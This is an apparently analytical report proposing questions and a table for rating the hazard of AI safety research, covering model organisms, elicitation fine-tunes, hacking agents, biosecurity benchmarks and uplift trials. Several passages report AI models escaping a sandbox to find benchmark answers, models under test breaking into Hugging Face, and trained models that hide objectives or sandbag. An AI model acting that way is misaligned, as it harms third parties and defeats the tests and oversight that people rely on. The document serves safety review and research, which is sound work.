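# Sorting AI safety research by how much hazardous capability it produces

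## What it means for safety research to produce a dangerous capability

Much AI safety research tests existing models without changing them, for example by counting how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Other projects create something dangerous or a deliberate imitation of something dangerous. One team might train a model to deceive its users so that a second team can try to detect the deception. Another project might remove a model's refusals to find out how much it could help someone plan a biological attack.

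A hazardous capability is a skill that lets an AI system, or a person using it, cause serious harm. The usual example is finding and exploiting software flaws. People who approve, fund or publish safety research need to know which projects produce such a capability, because safety research includes both surveying chatbot answers and training an agent to hack, which call for different reviews.

### Abilities, tendencies and safeguards

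A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces from the text it is given. During pre-training, the first stage of training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model gains its broad knowledge during pre-training, including its knowledge of chemistry and programming.

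After pretraining, developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on a much smaller body of chosen material, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This can be very cheap. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model. A safety team, or anyone else who has the model's weights, can therefore alter its behaviour without a frontier developer's budget.

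Developers also add safeguards: trained refusals, filters that block harmful requests and answers, and monitors that track how people use the system. These restrict the use of a hazardous capability without removing it. A model that refuses to write malicious code may still be able to write it. Safeguards have improved, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but users still sometimes get around them to obtain harmful answers. Safeguards offer less protection for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. They are easier to remove, people can run the model where nobody monitors its use, and the developer cannot recall it.

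A model's disposition is what it tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. A model may be able to break into computers but almost never try, or it may lie constantly but be too weak to do any damage. Training can change a model's disposition. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers pre-trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and varied how much of the training text described AI systems behaving badly or well. Extra documents about misbehaving AI led to notably more misbehaviour, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. The team shared its models openly, which seems reasonable because models this small have limited capabilities, even if they misbehave.

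### Three things researchers build

A model organism is a model to which researchers deliberately give a harmful disposition so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve a similar purpose. *AuditBench* (2026) describes earlier work by Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to have a hidden objective of pursuing whatever earned reward in training, whether or not its developers wanted that. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded. Researchers run such exercises to learn which auditing methods work. In a study by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could see only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

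Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training. An elicitation fine-tune is a model that researchers have trained further to show how dangerous it could be made. The biosecurity group SecureBio produced one to study whether releasing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic agents. A co-author who posts on the LessWrong forum as a_g pointed out that the team had trained the model on public material about gain-of-function viruses, as well as training it to accept every request. The paper's abstract did not mention the virus training. A reviewer would want to know about it because removing refusals shows what a model already knows, whereas teaching it virology shows what a determined person could turn it into.

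A red-team agent is an AI system that acts as an attacker over many steps, to test defences or measure attack skill. It combines a model with software that lets it use tools, keep notes and follow a plan with little supervision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and agents have improved a good deal since. From such a run, defenders learn which flaws to repair, and evaluators learn how skilled the model is at attacking. The builders may not need to change the model's weights. But an agent acts, so a mistake in setting up the test can have consequences that a chatbot's bad answer would not.

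Safety research projects fall into four kinds, depending on what they change in the AI system. Observation changes nothing. Safeguard removal takes away refusals or filters but leaves the system's skills as they were. Disposition training gives the system a new tendency, such as lying about its goals. Skill addition enables the system to do something it could not do before. Real projects mix these kinds. SecureBio's, for example, combined safeguard removal with skill addition.

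### The dilemma of testing a defence

To show that a lie detector for AI systems works, researchers need an AI system that lies. Similarly, to test a filter against biological misuse, they need a model that can give dangerous answers, because otherwise a lack of dangerous output is little evidence that the filter works. The model used in such a test may itself be hazardous, and it may exist only because someone wanted to test a defence.

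OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The last step of its plan was to deliberately train misaligned models, meaning models that pursue ends their developers do not intend, and confirm that the company's techniques detected the worst kinds. The commentary *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* raised two objections. The first was that such tests seem fine on systems that are not dangerous, but testers will not know with confidence when they have moved on to systems that are. The second was that testers plant only faults they have thought of, while the faults that matter most are the ones nobody anticipated, so a good score could lead people to proceed when they should stop. Better containment would help with the danger but would not prevent this false confidence.

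Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show how serious the second problem is. They argue that grading a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without considering what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and the worrying AI system is the one that resembles the poker player. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice looks deceptive, but Smith and colleagues think it is probably closer to the dog. A model instructed to play a deceitful character is no clearer a case, since it may just be going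 along with a fiction. They regard fine-tuned model organisms as promising, but it is still difficult to establish what the model believes and why it acts as it does.

The natural remedy is a more realistic test object. *AuditBench* noted that models which confess freely are trivial to catch and poor approximations of concealed misalignment, so it built models that resist direct questioning. These models make a better test, but they are also better at hiding things. If this approach is taken far enough, the ideal test object is a highly capable system that deceives people strategically, which is what the defence was supposed to guard against.

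How much this matters depends on what the defence is for. If the concern is a disposition, researchers can often learn a lot from a harmless stand-in. For example, to test whether a code reviewer notices sabotage, they can train a model to insert a bug that deletes one worthless file. The result may not carry over to a real saboteur, but with a weak model the hazard is close to nil. Capabilities are harder to study safely. Proxy tasks help up to a point, but a team that wants to know how capable someone could make a model at weapons work eventually has to try to do so itself. If the attempt succeeds, the team has a dangerous model on its own machines.

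Avoiding research into dangerous capabilities also has drawbacks. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Some of the evidence they lacked can only come from experiments that need careful review.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Biologists have a similar argument about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed cases make pathogens more dangerous, but most of the field is less hazardous. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, identified about 7,000 publications from 2000 to mid-2022 that used gain-of-function or loss-of-function methods. Only a subset of such studies involves highly virulent pathogens that could spread widely among people. A contributor to the forum thread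 *advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy* suggested avoiding the term "gain-of-function" because it is so broad, with examples ranging from drought-resistant plants to bird flu that can pass between mammals.

An undated forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, applied the term "gain of function" to AI. Its author, who admitted to being fairly confused, distinguished capabilities, which people want AI systems to have, from gains of function, which no sane person wants, such as a model's ability to tell whether it is in real use. The author asked whether anyone should do research that produces gains of function and, if not, how anyone could test a proposed solution before the first time it had to work. The author imagined a detector for the set of abilities that would let a model disempower humanity, and saw no way to test it without building some of those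 abilities.

The suggested precautions were modest. Researchers might keep to toy environments and be more cautious about posting code online, where later models would train on it. The worry about training data looks better founded now than it probably did then, given what *Alignment Pretraining* found about text on misbehaving AI, though that study varied documents about AI, not code.

Dividing abilities by whether sane people want them does not work, because many sane people want a system that finds software flaws, including the people whose job is to fix them. One reply on the forum pointed out that the definition in biology concerns particular functions, such as causing disease or infecting new hosts, so a bacterium that gains the ability to make insulin does not count. For AI, somebody therefore has to name the dangerous functions. The reply suggested that finding unknown software flaws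 should not be among the training tasks of Gato, a general-purpose model from DeepMind. Another reply argued that "All technological development is gain-of-function research on matter," and that the important question is how dangerous the gained function is.

That seems right, and it gives a reviewer something to examine instead of a label. How dangerous a function is depends on the baseline, which is the most dangerous comparable thing already available to the people who might misuse it. A hacking model in a locked laboratory adds little if a better one is free to download. Danger also depends on exposure, meaning how easily the project's product could act on the outside world, be stolen or be published. A project's hazard level is low, moderate or high depending on its exposure and how much capability it adds over the baseline.

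Some early opinion was relaxed about exposure. *Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?*, a forum note, tentatively suggested, without endorsing it, training a model to show "gradient hacking", a hypothetical failure in which a model manipulates its own training. This might reveal the model size at which the failure could appear. The note's concerns included careless laboratories and misuse, since a public release would save a malicious developer much of the work. An accidental leak like that of a virus was harder to imagine, because somebody would have to install the harmful component on purpose.

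*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) took accidents more seriously. Software is easy to copy, so one leak or hack could spread a dangerous system beyond its developer's control, and gain-of-function research on advanced AI might uncover capabilities far worse than the researchers expected. The paper therefore called for strict safety procedures, oversight and responsible sharing of information. It gave no example of such an experiment going wrong. In its closest case, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a reward, and the model learned overnight to write hateful and sexually explicit text.

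In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Nobody had to build this behaviour into the models on purpose. The break-in affected a real organisation, so deciding which experiments need which review became a practical question.

By the end of August the comparison had reached the opinion pages. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), the former New York City politician Joe Borelli likened such incidents to laboratory leaks and called for mandatory reporting, citing the White House's recent order against funding gain-of-function work. In October the virologist Angela Rasmussen reversed the comparison in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), objecting that virologists already work under institutional, local, federal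 and sometimes international regulation. Such rules can set gates, points at which a project may not continue until a named reviewer approves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February that AI risk management remained largely voluntary and that only a few legal regimes had begun to make parts of it compulsory.

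## Questions that sort a research project

To place a gate sensibly, reviewers need to know which projects it should stop. There is no standard scheme for deciding this. The five questions below, and the table that turns the answers into a hazard level, are this report's own proposal, based on ideas from several published sources.

1. What does the project change: nothing, the safeguards, the disposition or the skill?
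2. What exists afterwards that did not exist before: weights, data, a method, a working agent?
3. How far does that product exceed the baseline?
4. What is its exposure?
5. Can anyone undo it?

The order of the questions matters because nobody can compare a product with the baseline before knowing what the product is, and teams tend to overlook some of their products until somebody asks what they mean to change.

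### What the project changes

A project counts as observation, safeguard removal, disposition training or skill addition, depending on what it changes. Observation includes both recording a model's internal activity and asking it thousands of questions. Every model organism falls under disposition training. A team can add a skill through further training, or through tools and instructions, which leave the weights unchanged.

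Reviewers should record every kind that applies. On a form with room for only one answer, they would probably have listed SecureBio's project as safeguard removal, and nobody would have asked about the virology.

The four kinds, from observation to skill addition, are not ranked by danger. If a university team teaches a small model to exploit a ten-year-old software flaw that free tools already exploit, it adds a skill without making anyone worse off. If a developer trains its strongest unreleased model to pursue a secret goal and lie about it, the model learns no new skill, but it could already hack and carry out long projects, and it may now do both against the people in charge of it. Observation is not always safe either, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test.

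### What the project leaves behind

Weights, data, methods and agents escape in different ways. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model. An agent can do damage before anyone copies it. A method may be short enough to describe in a paragraph, and a laboratory can't keep it secret once several people know it.

Data are the easiest product to overlook. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an exercise in which a generative model built for drug discovery was used to search for toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, some of them known agents and some new. Other chemists have similar models, so a reviewer who thought only about guarding the model would have guarded the wrong thing. The exercise added the list and the knowledge that making one is quick.

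The products of a research project include any tests it creates. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how well AI agents carry out biological tasks with both useful and dangerous applications. The project changed no model, but its creators still withheld one prompt, about evading screening, and built the tasks around capabilities that the public literature already documents. They acknowledged that publication might still draw attention to the subject, but judged that the benefit of systematic safety testing was worth that risk.

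### A baseline that moves

Earlier work also judged capabilities against what people already have. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for capabilities serious enough to trigger burdensome precautions, and counted only those that would create a risk beyond what society faces by default. The company policies he quoted made similar comparisons. Google's referred to harm "compared to other means", and Anthropic's mentioned search engines and textbooks. For most hazardous skills, the right comparison is now the best free AI model rather than a textbook, and the best free model changes every few months.

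Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good illustration, although it is a commercial product and not a safety project. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched it on 23 October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rising steadily as post-training increased. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage, where the model learns from rewards. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

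Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test. Each task involves a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and the model has to get the software to run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
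| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

How much the cuts achieved depends on the comparison. The released model still scores nearly 48 points higher than Kimi K3 and solves four in five of these tasks, so it is not harmless. But people could already get DeepSeek's open-weight model. On this test, the cuts look small in absolute terms, but they took Kimi from 4.8 points above DeepSeek's model to 4.7 points below it.

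Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, quoted the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot also argued that the model remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. This is the weaker defence, because people can usually use proprietary models only through a service the developer controls, where the developer can watch for attacks and ban attackers. Someone banned by Anthropic or OpenAI can still run Kimi at home. The baseline is what potential attackers can get and use, so the relevant comparison is with DeepSeek.

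Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Suppose a safety team had trained a model to hack in August, and that it solved 60% of Moonshot's tasks. If Kimi K3 was the best free model at the time, the team's model was almost twice as good. By the middle of November anyone could download two better ones, so the team's model was much less worth stealing, even though it had not changed. A hazard level therefore needs a date, and somebody should reassess it after a major open-weight release.

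Measurements of how quickly open-weight models catch up vary with the task. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. The better of the two models, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on short, specific hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general capability. On the day its weights were released, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released.

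The comparison should also include price. One long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker may accept that because about seventy runs cost the same as one with a closed model.

Free models still lagged on the hardest hacking tasks in July 2026. In a British and American government assessment that month, reported in TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 32% to 24% on a test of exploit writing. But Kimi K3 never achieved full control on 41 tasks involving the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 of them, on average. This gap weakens the argument, made by some people, that restrictions are pointless because free models have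 caught up. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made that argument in June, during the debate over access to Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking skills.

Even a short lag is useful, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use the time to find and repair flaws first. AISI makes this point, which seems a sufficient answer to Uren. A project whose product is already below the baseline adds little, but one whose product won't be below it for another six months could do a good deal of harm in the meantime.

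Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A team that fine-tunes an unreleased model may therefore be further ahead of the baseline than any public comparison suggests, and its employer may be the only one who can tell. Relative judgements can also miss a gradual rise in capability. If every developer adds a few points to the last open release, the baseline climbs a long way without any single release looking reckless. Reviewers should therefore record the absolute level as well as the margin. Karnofsky's thresholds provide a fixed standard. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.

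### Exposure and the possibility of undoing it

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing existential risks from AI, take over an equation from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs in the equation mean only that the factors interact. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a chemical plant as an example. Its owners can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building the plant far from where people live, and vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "hazard" for the source of danger alone, whereas the hazard levels proposed here cover both the source and exposure to it. The levels leave out vulnerability because it mostly depends on other people, such as those who patch software.

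Exposure is usually the easiest of these factors for a research team to change. The same fine-tuned model can sit on a disconnected machine that three people may use, or on a shared server with an internet connection. But exposure in practice may differ from the plan. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, in August to look for a benchmark's answers online. A reviewer should ask what would happen if containment failed, especially when the model is good at finding software flaws.

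A longer version of the equation divides the risk by the ability to cope with or recover from an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system, in which case the risk has no limit. Most research accidents would be less severe, but the ability to recover also matters for ordinary publication. A team can delete weights if it knows where every copy is, but nobody can recall an open release or a published method.

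Reviewers therefore have to assess an irreversible step before it happens. If the weights stay on a sealed machine, reviewers can approve the training run and decide on publication after seeing the results, but they have to review an agent that acts on live systems from its first hour before it starts.

### From answers to a hazard level

What the project changes and what it leaves behind tell the reviewer which thing to judge. The table then combines the baseline with exposure.

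| Capability compared with the baseline | Contained: sealed machines, few people with access, no release | Partly exposed: many users, some network access, or a published method | Fully exposed: public weights, or action on live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No greater | Low | Low | Low for a release, moderate for action on live systems |
| Somewhat greater | Low | Moderate | High |
| Much greater, or unknown | Moderate | High | High |

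If a reviewer is unsure which of two levels fits a project and nobody could undo the result, the higher level applies. Reviewers using the table judge each case, as some biosafety rules require, while other biosafety rules rely on lists of named agents.

Disposition training needs a slightly different comparison because it adds willingness rather than skill. The reviewer should ask what the finished model as a whole could do if it acted on its new tendency, and whether people can already get anything similar. The small misbehaving models from *Alignment Pretraining* rate low, even though the team released them, because free models that can do more harm are easy to find. A secretly disloyal version of a company's best model has no free equivalent, so it goes in the bottom row and starts at moderate, however well it is secured.

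A virology fine-tune like SecureBio's could rate low for hazard if it stayed on a sealed machine and contained only slightly more knowledge than free models. Publishing the same file would raise the rating to high.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder case to rate. Judged by hacking scores, the released model is low, but the uncut version would have been high if released in the same way. That is an uncomfortably large jump for a difference of 9.5 points on one benchmark. It reflects a real feature of the baseline, because a small difference matters only if it puts a model past the baseline. But a model can trail on one set of hacking tasks and lead on another, so a single test is not enough to rate a large public release as low.

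### Other ways to sort

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a different criterion, which is whether the work improves the balance between safety and general capability. A researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure by improving that measure alone or by making the model more capable at everything. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the general gain a capabilities externality, and argue that it leaves the effect on safety unclear, since a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes and can also do more damage. They advise researchers to measure how much a method improves its safety goal and how much it changes rough indicators of general capability, such as accuracy in recognising images. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing unusual inputs. Scores on it tend to rise with general accuracy, but researchers can also improve them separately.

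Some well-known safety work looks doubtful by this standard. Training a model on its users' preferences tends to make it generally more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Making models more truthful has the same drawback to the extent that this means making them more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend working on honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

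This is a good test of whether safety research is speeding up AI as a whole, but it is much less useful for research that produces dangerous objects. A model organism that lies about its goals will usually improve neither a safety score nor general capability, so there are no gains to compare.

Some researchers say that they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems require no such advance, and that safety researchers can let others raise capabilities and then study the result. This is close to the baseline argument. An experiment that would produce an unusually good hacking model today may add no new capability if it is run in six months, so a reviewer can fairly ask whether the team could wait. Sometimes it can't. For example, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know beforehand how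 dangerous the model could become.

Another criterion is harmful uplift, the extra help a system gives someone who wants to cause harm. Karnofsky's proposed tripwires include the ability to advise a nonexpert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) offers a framework for measuring uplift, and researchers also run uplift trials, which compare people with and without an AI model's help. The five questions draw heavily on this approach, especially the baseline. But uplift to users alone does not capture the risk of a model causing harm without being asked, which is the usual worry with disposition training. Karnofsky also had widely deployed models in mind, so a model that only three people can access needs a judgement about exposure as well.

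The researchers' intent is a poor guide to a project's hazard. Every project in a safety team's portfolio aims to reduce harm, from a survey of biased answers to an attempt to build the most dangerous model possible, so intent cannot separate them. Intent also doesn't affect what a thief could do with a model's weights. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They want the field to include work on bias and privacy alongside work on catastrophes, and they do not offer their definition as a guide to hazard. Intent does matter later, when deciding whether the knowledge is worth the hazard.

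The drug-discovery model that listed toxic molecules shows how far these criteria can diverge. It became no more capable in general, so it produced no capabilities externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not regard such work as harmless, and they mention machine-learning drug discovery as having pushed the boundaries of chemical weapons, but their balance does not measure that harm. A reviewer who looked for harmful uplift would be alarmed, though perhaps not extremely so, because somebody still has to make the chemical and anyone can already read about the known agents on the list. Judged by intent, the exercise is safety research if a team ran it as a warning and something much worse if a poisoner ran it, even though the list of molecules would be the same.

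A reviewer using the five questions would focus on the list of new molecules rather than the model. Nobody knows how much the molecules would help an expert chemist, so the list goes in the bottom row. Its rating is moderate while a few people keep it in secure storage, and high if they publish it. A general account that names no molecules is a different product and deserves a separate rating.

For preference training, the criteria give the opposite results. Researchers pursue it with good intentions, and it gives a would-be attacker little direct help, but it does badly on the balance between safety and capability. The table would usually rate its hazard as low. This is a limitation of the table, because its levels measure the danger of a particular product, and a project can score low while helping to speed up the whole field.

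### Whether observing differs from creating

All of this assumes that observing a system is different from making something, but a critic could reply that the difference is one of degree. Plain questions bring out part of what a model can do, and better prompts, tools and a short fine-tune each bring out progressively more. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to elicit their capabilities. If it had, at what point would it have gone from measuring a model's hacking ability to creating it?

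Official evaluations can be difficult to classify. TechInformed reports that in the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, the testers ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. The assessment therefore included safeguard removal, although most people would call it an observation. Benchmarks are also difficult to classify, because a set of hard tasks with a marking scheme can double as practice material.

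Developers also create hazardous skills without intending to. Maier writes that nobody had trained Kimi K3.1 Pro to hack on purpose. That description is generous, since the training mix contained security exercises, but much of the skill did come from general training in code. If ordinary product development creates more hacking ability than most safety projects do, it seems odd to single out the safety projects for creating it.

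The critic is mostly right, and the argument is a decisive objection to any rule that exempts evaluations from review. It is a weaker objection to the five questions, because the hazard level depends on capability and exposure, both explicitly matters of degree, rather than on the kind of project. Ordinary products can be more hazardous than research, which is a reason to review them too.

Another question is what exists after the project ends. An evaluation leaves scores and transcripts, while fine-tuning leaves a model file that other people can run. The question also covers agents, whose prompts and tools are as easy to copy as weights.

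Gradual drift is harder to deal with. A team may begin with a questionnaire and end, five months later, with an agent that nobody would have approved at the start, without taking any step that seemed to need permission. The best remedy is probably for the team to answer the questions again whenever it saves new weights, gives the system a new tool or network connection, or measures a score above the baseline, since these events are easy to recognise. In the last case the model hasn't changed, but the team has learned that a file it had been treating as ordinary needs better security.

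## Studies that observe existing models

Observational studies include benchmarks, trials in which people use a model, research on its internal activity, and analysis of past conversations. If the model is already public, such a study adds no capability over the baseline and usually rates low. An unreleased model needs the same protection as it did before the study.

The exceptions come from what else a study leaves behind, including test questions, written plans and people who have learned something new.

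### Benchmarks

A question-and-answer benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked at how eight AI companies tested for biological risk and found three such benchmarks in common use. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virus research, LAB-Bench covers general laboratory research, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy covers hazardous knowledge through textbook-style questions. The virology test is hard enough that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

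A low benchmark score is good evidence that a model adds little danger. Ho and Berg point out that high scores are much harder to interpret, because benchmarks leave out most of the difficulties of real laboratory work. By mid-2025 models scored close to full marks on most public biology benchmarks, so a reviewer could learn little from a high score about how far a model exceeded the baseline.

Many benchmarks contain nothing dangerous. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. A reviewer could probably rate the benchmark's hazard as low after reading a few of the tasks.

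An attacker may learn from a benchmark on a dangerous subject which steps matter and how to do some of them. The benchmark can also be used to train a model, like the exercises that gave Kimi part of its hacking skill. Benchmark designers want automatic marking because marking by hand takes too long, but the same program could score a model's attempts during training. A reviewer should therefore ask who will get the marking program as well as who will see the questions.

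Keeping questions private also keeps the test useful. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers ended data collection early for one of those benchmarks.

### What ABC-Bench published and withheld

*ABC-Bench*, from SecureBio researchers, is harder to rate. Its three tasks are steps on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence. In one, an agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join. In another, it disguises an order so that a DNA supplier's safety checks miss it. In the third, it writes code for a robot that joins the pieces. A program gives partial credit for each requirement that an answer meets. For comparison, biologists with doctorates or similar experience had up to five hours to attempt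 each task without AI.

| Task | Experts' mean score | Range of models' mean scores |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Evading safety checks | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

The scores for evading safety checks come from only four of the eight models, because three refused every attempt and another refused about 90% of them. The comparison may also be unfair to the experts, who had to write code for design work they would normally do by hand or with specialised software. Performance on the robot task did carry over to a real laboratory, where a model's scripts correctly assembled a supplier's test DNA in all three experiments after a person had passed error messages back to the model.

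SecureBio's defence that public literature already documents these capabilities holds for the design and robot tasks, whose instructions it published. But SecureBio reports in its results section that nobody has published a method for the evasion task, and gives this as a reason the models did worse on it. It can defend that task only on the grounds that it withheld the instructions and that the test is valuable to the major developers, who run it before releasing their models.

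This defence seems reasonable but incomplete. *ABC-Bench* lists how well each model did on the evasion task and how often it refused, so a reader who wants help with evasion learns which models to try. Developers need the same figures to see whose safeguards work. Leaving out the models' names would probably not have protected much, because two of the models that complied were open-weight, and both scored at least twice the experts' average.

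A reviewer would do best to rate the parts separately. The design and robot tasks are low hazard. Nobody outside the project can say how much the evasion instructions and their marking program would help an attacker, so they go in the bottom row of the table. Their hazard is therefore moderate while SecureBio keeps them secure, and high if it publishes them. SecureBio likewise separates evasion from the other two capabilities when it advises developers to block evasion for everyone and offer the others in tiers.

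However, companies can withhold more than safety requires. Ho and Berg found that companies described most of their private biological tests so briefly that outsiders could not tell what the tests measured. In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set a danger threshold at five times that score, which would seem to be 125%. The company did not explain whether scores could exceed 100%, although publishing the scale's range would not have helped an attacker.

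### Human uplift trials

An uplift trial comes closer to real misuse than a benchmark, because people attempt the tasks themselves. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a simple ratio for the result:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

Both groups can use ordinary tools such as search engines. If U is 1, the AI made no difference, and if U is 5, people did five times as well with it. When nobody can do the task without the AI, U becomes infinite, and the proposal treats this as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. The proposed design also tests the model alone to show whether the people contribute anything.

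Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices computer-based biology tasks, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm as well as good, despite the models' safeguards.

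An uplift trial counts as observation because it doesn't change the AI system. But it can still produce hazardous capability by teaching participants dangerous skills, which they can't be made to unlearn. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore recommends using harmless stand-in tasks. It also suggests that government AI safety institutes keep secure registers of study plans, where independent reviewers could check the methods before a trial begins.

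For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues brought 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The tasks were a careful stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Staff taught both groups safety but gave no technical help.

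The researchers used harmless materials and split the process into tasks that did not feed into one another, so nobody carried out the whole process on one virus. An ethics board approved the protocol. Advisers in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. U is therefore about 0.8, with an uncertainty range of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial does not rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

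The hazard of this trial was low, since the participants practised common laboratory techniques on harmless materials. The review form should still record some safeguard removal, because the models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. This mattered little here because the tasks were harmless and the participants could use the models only on the study's own devices, during sessions.

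The result is also less informative about newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a new analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group chose the right pieces of DNA for one task. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve of the 29 (41%) succeeded, which suggests that lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A team that wants to run a similar trial with real hazards therefore cannot use the 2025 result as evidence that its participants will learn little.

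Amazon used a much more hazardous task. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Some had an unreleased model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. By the study's criteria, the model gave material help only with radiological plans. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and when the test was repeated, the model's help no longer exceeded the threshold.

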